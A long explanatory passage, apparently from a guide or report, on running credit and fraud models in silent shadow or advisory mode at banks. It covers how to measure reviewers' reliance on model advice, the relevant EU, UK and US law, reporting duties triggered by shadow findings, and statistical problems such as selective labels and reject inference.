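Very different desks can have the same rate. Each of these invented loan desks handles 500 recommendations and overrides ten of them, or 2 per cent:

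| Desk | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Three desks can each override 2 per cent of a model's recommendations for different reasons. At desk A, the recommendations are good and the reviewers are excellent. At desk B, the recommendations are poor but the reviewers accept most of them, and at desk C every override is a mistake. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell which of these describes her desk.

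Outcomes help show whether staff were right to accept or override a recommendation. If staff override a recommended refusal and the borrower repays, the override was probably right. If they accept the refusal, the bank can't check the decision this way, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Fraud holds are a little easier to check, because a call to the customer may establish whether the payment is genuine while it is still on hold.

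Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because staff can meet it by rejecting good advice. Merely monitoring the override rate can change it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when their evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. The drop was equivalent to overturning 14 per cent of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted.

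A better test is to insert wrong recommendations on purpose, as with the payment drafts that name the wrong payee, and count how many the reviewers catch. The bank knows the right answer in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. It can take realistic examples from the model's own mistakes in the shadow run's log. It must make sure that a missed error can't affect a real customer and that the file contains enough information for a careful reviewer to find the mistake.

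The sample of inserted errors needs to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, but catching 140 of 200 narrows the range to about 63 to 76 per cent. Inserting ten errors a day would bring the bank to 200 in 20 working days and take up 20 minutes of review time a day. The inserted errors also give reviewers something to find on desks where real errors are rare.

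Time per case is useful mainly for spotting decisions made without reading the file, such as a ten-second decision on a file that takes a minute to read. More time doesn't always lead to better decisions, though. The specialists who saw Dreyfuss and Hoong's yes-or-no message were about 7 per cent faster and also more accurate than those who saw the full probability.

The most direct way to measure how a model's advice affects staff is to have them decide before they see it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this method in a military setting, where participants classified an aircraft, received a recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their answer. If a bank's reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's advice, the advice very likely caused the error. If she keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice, she has rejected help she needed. With only her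 final decision, the bank would have to guess whether either had happened.

Having staff decide twice takes longer, so a bank may want to do it only for a sample of cases. If the second decision adds half a minute per hold, doing it for all 500 holds raises the total work from 1,000 minutes to 1,250, while doing it for 50 raises it to 1,025.

If a fraud analyst's queue contains only payments that the model flagged, she knows its advice before she opens the file, even if the score is hidden. The bank has to mix in some payments that the model did not flag, without marking which is which. This also gives staff a chance to catch frauds the model missed. They can't check every payment, because two minutes on each of the other 99,500 daily payments would take about 415 people.

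## What the law makes of shadow and advisory output

If loan officers follow a model's recommendation almost every time, a court may treat the model's score as the decision, even though an officer signs each refusal. European, British and American law approach this problem differently. A silent shadow run avoids most of these rules because nobody acts on the score, but the bank may still have to act on what the run uncovers.

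### Scores as decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An automated loan refusal is a standard example. According to the National Law Review, a firm may make such decisions only with the person's consent or under certain other conditions, such as when they are necessary for a contract with that person. The GDPR protects individuals, so the article doesn't cover a hold on a company's wire, but it might cover a hold on someone's wages or house purchase.

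The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and OQ wanted to know how the agency had calculated OQ's score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders who bought its scores decided independently.

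The court rejected this argument. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the most important finding, that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

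That gap is smaller when one bank both runs the model and makes the loan. The ruling concerned a score that one firm passed to another, and the court has not extended it to a bank's own model. But the bank would be unwise to rely on that difference. If its officers almost always follow low scores, an applicant can make the simpler argument that the officers add nothing and the refusal is solely automated.

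The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose officers refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. That could count as "almost all cases", even though the officers and the model may be reacting to the same unpaid debts. The bank could find out by having officers decide a sample of cases before they see the score. If they would have refused 960 of the 1,000 without the score, it changes few decisions. If they would have refused only 600, it accounts for about 370 refusals. A court might still look only at the 97 per cent refusal rate, but the bank would have evidence of the score's effect.

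In a silent shadow run, nobody uses the score, so Article 22 should not apply, but only while access to the stored output remains closed. The European Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 in November 2025, so a bank should check which version applies when its run begins.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". As in the EU, the rules cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Most of the Act's main data protection changes were in force by February 2026, according to NI Business Info's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

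The new law is more permissive than the old one. A firm can generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, ask for a person to step in and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

A purely formal sign-off does not count as "meaningful" involvement. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says a firm must also consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button relies on profiling for the whole decision. One who spends half an hour with the applicant, as at the Chinese lender, has a much better claim to meaningful involvement, even if she usually agrees with the model.

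The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises firms to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful", and reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, planned updated guidance for spring 2026. A bank can prepare by keeping evidence of whether staff really review cases, such as how many planted errors they catch.

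British courts may consider SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the ruling came after the UK left the EU. A credit agency's score could therefore count as a decision in Germany but not in Britain, where the test concerns human involvement in taking the decision. As far as is publicly known, no British court has settled this.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

American credit law depends less on who or what made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender must generally send this notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough.

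When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons for a refusal to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If a low score led to the refusal, the letter to the applicant must give the factors that lowered the score. If the score was inconclusive and an officer refused the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

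Advisory use makes it harder to tell whether the stated reason for a denial is the real one. Suppose a model gives an applicant a low score because of a short credit history. The loan officer sees the score, looks through the file for something to support it and writes "insufficient income" in the denial letter. If the officer would have approved the same income without the score, the letter gives the wrong reason. Recording the officer's view before she sees the score would help catch this. The bank also needs to be able to identify the main factors behind the score accurately, and a generative model's own explanation doesn't guarantee that.

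In a silent shadow run, the refusal letter must give only the existing process's reasons. The bank can still use the run as a rehearsal by having the shadow system draft a letter for each applicant it would have turned down, storing the drafts and checking whether the reasons are specific and true. If the system can't give a proper reason for a third of its refusals, the bank finds out without misinforming any applicants.

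### How the EU AI Act classifies credit models

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by intended use. It sets demanding requirements for high-risk systems, including those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. The law distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is likely to be both.

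The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that a provider can't lower the classification "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A credit model that only advises is therefore as high-risk as one that refuses applicants by itself. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk classification.

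The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow them.

The draft leaves several banking systems outside this class:

| System | Position in the draft guidelines |
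|---|---|
| Credit score for a consumer loan or mortgage | High-risk |
| Creditworthiness of a company, from company data | Not high-risk |
| Fraud detection | Not high-risk if fraud detection is the main purpose |
| Detection of money laundering | Not high-risk unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Loan pricing separate from the credit assessment | Not high-risk |
| Loan pricing and credit assessment in one system | High-risk |
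| Monitoring of loans already granted, for the bank's own risk management | Not high-risk |

These duties therefore do not apply to the invented bank's fraud model, even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment, but they do apply to the credit model that receives the fraud score.

### The exception for preparatory tasks

Under the current text of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system on the high-risk list is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, or perform a preparatory task.

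The Commission reads the preparatory exception narrowly, although the exception sounds as if it covers advisory use. A tool is preparatory if it indexes an applicant's documents or finds the relevant lending policy, but not if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, because that output plays a decisive role. In Han's terms, some tools that "assist" may qualify, but those that "recommend" will not.

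The condition for detecting patterns seems to fit a shadow model better, since it covers comparisons with decisions staff have already made. A system could, for example, flag refusals that differ from how the bank treated similar applicants last year. But according to the draft, the system is not allowed to derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment, which is roughly what a shadow credit model does for each applicant.

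Profiling rules out most of the remaining uses of the exception. A system on the high-risk list always stays high-risk if it profiles individuals, even if its task is preparatory. Predicting from someone's income and payment history whether she will repay is profiling, so a consumer credit-scoring system can't use the exception, though a program that only sorts payslips and bank statements into folders can. The limit also protects employees. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks recruitment decisions for inconsistencies loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

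Banks can't avoid the classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one component extracts income figures, another summarises them and a third recommends a loan, the Commission would assess them as a whole. It would treat linked agents the same way.

A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before use and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduces the information the provider must register but keeps both duties.

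### When the high-risk duties begin

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services.

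High-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date must meet the new requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that the regulation doesn't explain what counts as substantial.

A bank that starts a shadow run in November 2027 and lets the model decide loans a few months later would be taking a risk by relying on the earlier date. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, or for the bank's own use, "for its intended purpose". If that purpose is to support credit decisions, a model whose scores nobody uses has arguably not entered service yet. Its first use would then be on real loans in 2028, when the full set of duties would apply.

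### Is a silent shadow run a real-world test?

The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. It defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

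A firm that tests a high-risk system in this way must submit a plan to the national authority that supervises the market, which for a bank is usually its financial supervisor, and get its approval. In many countries, 30 days without a reply counts as approval. The firm must also register the test, appoint qualified people to oversee it, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. A bank that gets the model from a supplier must agree with the supplier in writing who is responsible for what.

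Informed consent is the hardest condition for a bank to meet. Each participant must agree beforehand, after the bank has explained the test. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the bank to delete their data. Applicants who agree to take part may be more confident about their credit history than those who don't, so the results could make the model look better than it would for all applicants. Any deletions will also leave gaps in the log.

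It is unsettled whether a silent shadow run falls under these rules. It uses live data from real applicants to find out how the model would perform in real conditions, which suggests that it is a real-world test. But while the scores go unread, nobody is using the model for its intended purpose. The rules on consent and reversal also seem to assume that the system's output could affect the people involved, whereas a score that nobody sees leads to no decision that could be reversed.

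| Reading | Argument for it | Consequence for a consumer credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing before use | Nobody relies on the output | The AI Act does not apply, but other EU law does |
| Real-world testing | The cases and applicants are live | Plan, approval, registration, consent and time limit |
| Already in service | The bank is running the model on its own customers | Full high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |

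A truly silent run seems best classed as ordinary testing, because the Act defines real-world testing by the system's intended purpose and nobody is using the system for that purpose. This argument no longer holds once an officer deciding the loans can see the scores. An advisory pilot with real applicants is at least a real-world test, and if the bank has not met all the conditions for such a test, it may have put the system into service without realising it.

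The 2026 amendments extended real-world testing to AI in more kinds of products but did not define shadow use. The Commission still has to specify what a testing plan must contain, and could address the point then. Until it does, a bank could describe a shadow run to its supervisor before starting it and ask for a written view. Whether the run counts as a system in service will matter more after December 2027, when that status would bring the full set of duties.

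The time limit is also a poor fit for credit models, because a real-world test can last at most 12 months and a borrower may take longer than that to default. A bank that accepts the real-world reading would need to score the applicants within the limit, then switch the model off and wait for the outcomes.

### Duties on copied customer data

The GDPR applies to a silent run even if the AI Act does not. Each score is personal data about the customer, and calculating it is profiling whether or not anybody reads the result. The bank needs a legal basis for reusing the data, must tell customers about the use, may copy only the data needed for the test, and must set a date for deleting it. It will normally also have to assess the risks in writing before the run, since it is profiling people on a large scale.

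A customer can ask for a copy of her data, which may include her shadow score. The bank should decide before the shadow run how it would explain a score that had no effect on her. It should also store names and payment details separately from the log's hash chain, so that it can delete a customer's details without breaking the chain.

To test whether a credit model treats ethnic groups differently, a bank needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, which is data that banks usually avoid. The amended AI Act allows banks to use such data in exceptional cases if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The bank must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It then has to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

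### A finding of suspected money laundering

Suppose the invented bank also runs a shadow model that looks for money laundering. Over 60 days, the model flags 200 accounts that the existing rules passed. Investigators eventually review them and find that 30 look suspicious. The model had no power to act, but people at the bank now have information they may have a duty to report.

In the United States, banks must file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction meets the legal criteria, which for most money-laundering cases include a minimum of $5,000. They generally have 30 days from first detecting the facts that may justify a report, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. Under the American agencies' examination manual for these rules, this period does not start just because software has highlighted a transaction. The bank has time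 to review the alert but should do so promptly. The 200 flags therefore don't count as suspicions on their own, but the bank probably does have to report the 30 accounts that investigators find suspicious.

A silent run makes it unclear when the bank detected suspicious activity. If the model flags an account on day 3 and nobody opens the log until day 60, the bank can argue that it had detected nothing until then. An examiner could reply that the bank had reason to suspect the account from day 3 and chose not to look. The reporting rules don't mention unread output from an experimental model. The bank's argument would be fairly strong if the model were new and its accuracy unknown, but much weaker after three months in which most of its flags had proved correct.

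The bank can avoid most of this dispute by having a separate team review the flags every week. At half an hour per account, 200 accounts take 100 hours over the run. The team passes suspicious cases to the officer responsible for reporting, without telling the staff who work the ordinary alerts where those cases came from. The model still has no execution right, but the run is no longer silent for those accounts. The bank should record when it escalated each case and exclude later events on that account from the comparison, since a report may lead the bank to restrict or close the account.

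In the UK, the duty can fall on individuals. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, someone who works in a bank or other regulated business can commit an offence by failing to report money laundering as soon as practicable when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. This duty may apply to a data scientist who reads the shadow log, so she needs training and a way to report what she finds. In both countries, the bank must also avoid alerting the customer.

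### The 2018 statement on pilot programmes

The 30 accounts are also evidence of what the old rules missed. A bank might hesitate to run a better model if it expects examiners to use such evidence against it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the credit union regulator and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network addressed this concern in their *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* of December 2018.

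The agencies wrote that a pilot programme should not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, even if it fails. They gave the example of a bank testing an AI monitoring system that finds suspicious activity the bank's existing process missed. The agencies will not automatically assume that the existing process is deficient, and will assess it independently of the pilot's results.

The promise is limited, because examiners may still conclude from other evidence that the old rules are inadequate, and the statement did not excuse banks from reporting what a pilot finds. It also left the bank's managers to judge when a new method is ready to replace or supplement the old one. At 30 missed cases in 60 days, the bank would miss about 180 in a year. A manager who kept the model in shadow for that year without changing the old rules would struggle to justify the delay with a statement about experiments.

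The statement's status in late 2026 is unconfirmed. It was guidance, and the agencies have recently replaced other old guidance. A bank that wants to rely on it should ask its supervisor for the current position before the run starts. The reporting duty comes from law and applies whether or not the statement still stands.

### Other findings the bank may have to act on

The problem can be more urgent with a fraud model. Suppose the shadow model gives the $250,000 wire a fraud probability of 98 per cent, the existing rules release it and the company loses the money. The company may claim that the bank knew. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, information counts as an organisation's knowledge for a transaction once it reaches the person handling the transaction, or once it would have reached them if the organisation had used due diligence, which means having reasonable routines for passing on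 significant information.

The bank can answer that an untested score isn't significant information and that it had a good reason to keep the scores from its staff. It is uncertain how a court would respond. The answer is more convincing if the bank wrote down that reason before the run and set a condition for sharing the scores with staff, for example if by day 30 the model had caught a certain number of large frauds that the rules missed.

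A shadow run can also expose discrimination in the bank's current process. If the comparison shows that the current process refuses women more often than men with the same repayment record, the bank has evidence of a possible breach that predates the shadow model. It should investigate the current process immediately, even if it never adopts the shadow model.

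## What a shadow run can and cannot show

The log of a shadow run shows fairly exactly what the model would have recommended on real cases. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the bank had followed those recommendations, because some outcomes are missing and nobody reacts to recommendations that the bank doesn't act on.

### Agreement with the existing rules

The quickest measure to calculate is agreement, the share of cases where the model and the incumbent process reach the same decision. It requires no outcomes, so the bank can have it on the first day. At the invented bank, the daily results might look like this:

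| Invented example, per day | Existing rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments held | 400 | 500 |
| Frauds caught | 20 | 30 |
| Frauds missed | 30 | 20 |
| Legitimate payments held | 380 | 470 |

The rules and the model would hold 150 payments in common, 15 of them fraudulent. They disagree on 600 of the day's 100,000 payments, so they agree on 99.4 per cent. A model that never held anything would agree with the rules on 99.6 per cent, as would a perfect model that held all 50 frauds and nothing else. To reach 100 per cent, a model would have to reproduce all the rules' mistakes.

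Agreement with existing decisions is an especially poor goal when those decisions are often wrong. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) reports that American Express in the UK found its loan officers were less than 50 per cent correct at predicting whether borderline applicants would default. A decision tree, a simple model that works through a series of questions, classified 70 per cent of such applicants correctly. If the officers had been right exactly half the time, the tree could have agreed with them on at most 80 per cent of cases, so a bank that required 90 per cent agreement would have rejected the better method.

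Agreement can also make untested decisions look sound. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to rejected ones, and all the rejected applicants came out as medium or high risk. The paper took this to suggest that the past rejections were appropriately conservative and that the model had captured the legitimate reasons for them. But the scorecard and the past decisions could also agree because they share a mistake, and nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

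The disagreements are more useful. When the model and the rules disagree about holding a payment, exactly one of them is right, so the bank can tell which makes fewer mistakes by checking only those cases. Of the 600 disagreements at the invented bank, the model is right on 260 and the rules on 340. The rules therefore make 80 fewer mistakes a day, even though they catch fewer frauds.

The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions comparing a model with others as one way to assess whether its design is sound. It describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with actual outcomes, as a separate part of validation.

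### Precision, recall and cost

Precision is the share of recommended holds that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model would hold. The new model has a precision of 30 ÷ 500, or 6 per cent, and a recall of 30 ÷ 50, or 60 per cent. The rules have a precision of 5 per cent and a recall of 40 per cent. The model is better on both measures but still makes more mistakes in total, because it holds more payments. For a fairer comparison, the bank could limit the model to its 400 highest-scoring payments a day.

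Investigators can work out a model's precision by examining the accounts it flags. Recall is harder to measure because the bank also has to know about the crimes that nobody caught. Customers eventually report many payment frauds, but money laundering usually has no victim who would complain to the bank, so investigators have no reliable figure for a model's recall on it.

To weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other, the bank needs to put a price on them. If *L* is the average loss from a missed fraud and *c* the average cost of holding a legitimate payment, then

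*cost-weighted error = missed frauds × L + wrongful holds × c*.

With *L* at $2,000 and *c* at $20, the rules cost $67,600 a day and the model $49,400. But the model costs more than the rules if a wrongful hold costs more than about $222, because its 90 extra wrongful holds then outweigh the ten extra frauds it catches. A manager who wants to adopt the model could choose a low figure for *c* after seeing the results.

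### Calibration, stability and customer groups

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of 10,000 payments that it gives a 2 per cent chance of fraud, about 200 should be fraudulent. If only ten are, the real rate is 0.1 per cent. The expected loss on the $250,000 wire then falls from $5,000 to $250, which is less than the $300 cost of holding it. The bank would be holding payments it should release, even if the model ranked them very well from most to least suspicious.

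Analysts often measure the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score, the average of *(p − y)²*, where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, but a low score means little when fraud is rare. A model that gave every payment a 0.05 per cent probability of fraud would score about 0.0005 and be useless for finding fraud. The bank should therefore compare predicted and actual fraud rates within bands of predicted probability.

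The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks payments. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, so a model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

A model is stable if it gives the same answer each time it is run on the same case. A statistical scorer should be stable, but a generative model may not be. The bank can test this by running a sample of stored cases several times and counting how many recommendations change. A few repeats will often miss instability. If the model recommends holding a certain payment nine times out of ten, five runs will all agree about 59 per cent of the time. A stable model can still be inaccurate, since it may give the same wrong answer every time.

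Averages can hide poor results for particular customers, so the bank should repeat these measures for groups such as older people or recent immigrants. Recall is hard to measure for small groups because they have few frauds. A group that makes 1 per cent of the invented bank's payments would have about 30 frauds in the whole run. If the model catches 18 of them, its true recall for the group could plausibly be from 41 to 77 per cent. Wrongful holds are easier to compare because there are more of them. The group's expected share is 282, so twice that many would be a clear reason to investigate.

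### Errors too rare to appear

Some mistakes are so serious that the bank wants almost none of them, such as a hold that stops a company's entire payroll. Suppose staff check 600 of the 30,000 holds the model recommended, chosen at random, and find no such error. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest rate that still gives at least a 5 per cent chance of this result is the solution of

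*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, which is approximately *p = 3/n*.

This is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, for use with more than 30 cases.

For 600 checks with no severe errors, the limit is 0.5 per cent. At 500 holds a day, the bank can't rule out 2.5 severe errors a day, or 150 over another 60 days. If staff had found one severe error in the 600, the limit would rise to about 0.8 per cent, or four a day.

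Checking more of the recommended holds helps, but slowly. At two minutes each, 600 checks take 20 hours and all 30,000 would take 1,000 hours. Even if the bank found no severe errors in all 30,000, it could not rule out one every 20 days in future use. The checks also cover only holds, so they can't detect a severe error among the 99,500 payments a day that the model would release.

The rule assumes that the checks are independent, but errors often cluster. To save time, a reviewer might check ten holds from each of 60 companies. If the model misreads a company's payment pattern, its decisions on that company's ten holds will tend to be wrong together. In the worst case, the 600 checks are equivalent to only 60 independent ones, and the limit rises to 5 per cent, or 25 severe errors a day.

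Choosing the 600 at random from the whole run solves this problem for the run, but not for the future. A broken data feed, for example, could spoil every recommendation on the day it happens. The bank has observed only 60 days, so even if none had such a fault, it can't rule out faults on 5 per cent of days, or about 18 days a year.

### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

Credit models have a further problem called selective labels. The bank learns whether an applicant repays only if the incumbent process approved the loan. Imagine a shadow run with 10,000 applicants, of whom the incumbent approves 6,000 and the model would approve 6,500:

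| Who would approve | Applicants | Does the bank see repayment? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5,500 | Yes |
| Incumbent only | 500 | Yes |
| Model only | 1,000 | No |
| Neither | 3,000 | No |

If 3 per cent of the 5,500 default, there are 165 defaults. The other 1,000 applicants whom the model would approve never got a loan. If none of them would have defaulted, the model's default rate is 165 ÷ 6,500, or about 2.5 per cent. If all would have defaulted, it is 1,165 ÷ 6,500, or about 17.9 per cent. The shadow run alone can't narrow this range.

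A shadow run can't even show which method is better. If 6 per cent of the 500 applicants approved only by the incumbent default, the incumbent's overall default rate is 3.25 per cent. The model's rate would be lower only if no more than 46 of the 1,000 applicants approved only by the model defaulted, and the bank has no repayment records for them.

A longer run doesn't help, because the same proportion of outcomes would be missing even with a million applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of outcomes are known, half of them good and half bad. A model that always predicts a good outcome and one that always predicts a bad outcome are equally accurate on that quarter. Either could be much better overall, depending on the hidden outcomes, but the records would be identical in both cases.

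The gap in repayment between approved and refused applicants can be large. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. In that sample, 66 per cent of borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39 per cent of those approved in the normal way. An evaluation based only on the normal approvals would have greatly understated the risk of lending to applicants in general.

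Selective labels also distort comparisons between customer groups. If the old process approved women only when their files were exceptionally strong, the women it approved would repay well, and the bank would learn little about those it refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that most methods for building fair models do not adjust for outcomes missing in this way.

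The problem is milder for fraud models, because payments that only the model would have held still go out, and their outcomes eventually become known.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. In the simplest version, a model trained on approved applicants predicts which refused applicants would have defaulted. This works only if refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded details. That assumption fails when staff use information missing from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of lenders who manually refuse applicants with a county court judgment that the scorecard doesn't take into account.

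In a variant called parcelling, the bank assumes that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores. If it assumes that the 1,000 extra borrowers default at twice the 3 per cent rate, it adds 60 defaults and gets an overall rate of about 3.5 per cent. This figure depends entirely on the assumed doubling, so it is less certain than it looks.

Kozodoi and colleagues propose using the old model's scores as probabilities instead. The bank uses them to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, measures the new model's performance, repeats this many times and averages the results. At Monedo, the typical error in estimating the bad rate among loans a scorecard would approve was 1.3 percentage points with this method and 3.6 points when refused applicants were ignored. In simulations, the method did better than ignoring refusals even when the old scores were badly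 wrong. These results are encouraging, but the real-data test comes from one lender with automated approvals, and the researchers were testing their own method.

They found less benefit in using inferred outcomes to train models. Their best method raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668.

Off-policy estimation uses past decisions to estimate how a different decision method would have performed. One approach gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble those the bank usually refuses. If the incumbent approved one in five applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant of that kind counts as five. This approach requires that the recorded data explain the old decisions and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A strict cut-off breaks the second condition. If the bank refused everyone with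 a score below 600, it has no borrowers to represent them.

"Doubly robust" estimates combine these weights with predicted outcomes and are right on average if either part is correct. They suit lending poorly because the bank sees no outcome for a refusal. At Monedo, a version adapted to lending was off by 11.7 points on the bad rate among approved loans, worse than ignoring the refusals. Weighting alone was off by 3.2 points, only slightly better than ignoring them.

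If several loan officers decide cases, the bank can learn from the differences in their decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as a natural experiment. For example, suppose two officers each get 1,000 similar applicants. One approves 600, of whom 21 default, and the other approves 700, of whom 35 default. The extra 100 approvals account for 14 defaults, assuming that the bank assigns cases roughly at random and that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. The comparison provides no information about applicants whom both officers would refuse.

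Mansouri instead calculates how far the result could move under a stated limit. The limit, *Γ*, caps how much the odds of default can differ between applicants with hidden outcomes and similar applicants with known ones. If *p* is the known default rate, the highest rate allowed among the hidden cases is

*Γp ÷ (1 − p + Γp)*.

If similar approved applicants default at 3 per cent and *Γ* is 2, the 1,000 extra borrowers could default at anything from 1.5 to 5.8 per cent, which puts the model's overall rate between about 2.8 and 3.4 per cent. With a *Γ* of 5, the upper end of the overall rate rises to 4.6 per cent. The bank has to justify its choice of *Γ* with outside knowledge, but readers can see how much the result depends on that choice.

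### Approving some refused applicants at random

The most convincing remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the applicants whom the incumbent would refuse. If the bank lent to 200 of the 1,000 and 12 defaulted, the plausible default rate for the whole group would be about 3 to 10 per cent. The range for the model's overall default rate would narrow from 2.5–17.9 per cent to about 3.0–4.1 per cent.

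If the bank lends to a sample drawn only from refused applicants the model would approve, the model's output affects who gets a loan, and the run is no longer silent. The bank can avoid this by choosing at random from all 4,000 refused applicants. It would then need to make about 800 loans to include 200 applicants the model would approve, and many of the other 600 might default. A bank that can't afford this could instead accept that the run isn't silent for the sampled cases and get approval for a small live trial.

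The sample has to stay random. If officers can remove applicants who worry them, the remaining borrowers will make the whole group look safer than it is. The loans should also have the amounts and interest rates that the model would offer, because a borrower who can repay $1,000 may not be able to repay $10,000. The bank must leave out applicants it cannot legally lend to, so the results won't apply to them.

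Sometimes an outcome exists but the bank doesn't have it. A refused applicant may have borrowed from another lender, and a credit agency may know whether she repaid. Getting this information costs money, so Mansouri ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16 per cent when the same share was recovered at random.

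### How people would respond to a live model

Hospitals also run models silently. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting a kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, the affected side and the image format. After they addressed these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. A shadow run in a bank can similarly expose a changed data format before it affects a customer.

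However, an accurate model isn't necessarily useful. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running medical models on live records, argues that the final test of a model is how its use affects patients, which a silent trial can't measure.

For a bank, part of that effect depends on how customers react. The 470 legitimate payments that the model would hold each day still go out during the run, so the bank can't see how many customers would miss a house purchase, complain or move to another bank because of a hold. The $20 cost of a wrongful hold therefore remains a guess. A shadow run also can't show whether applicants would accept the interest rates a credit model proposes.

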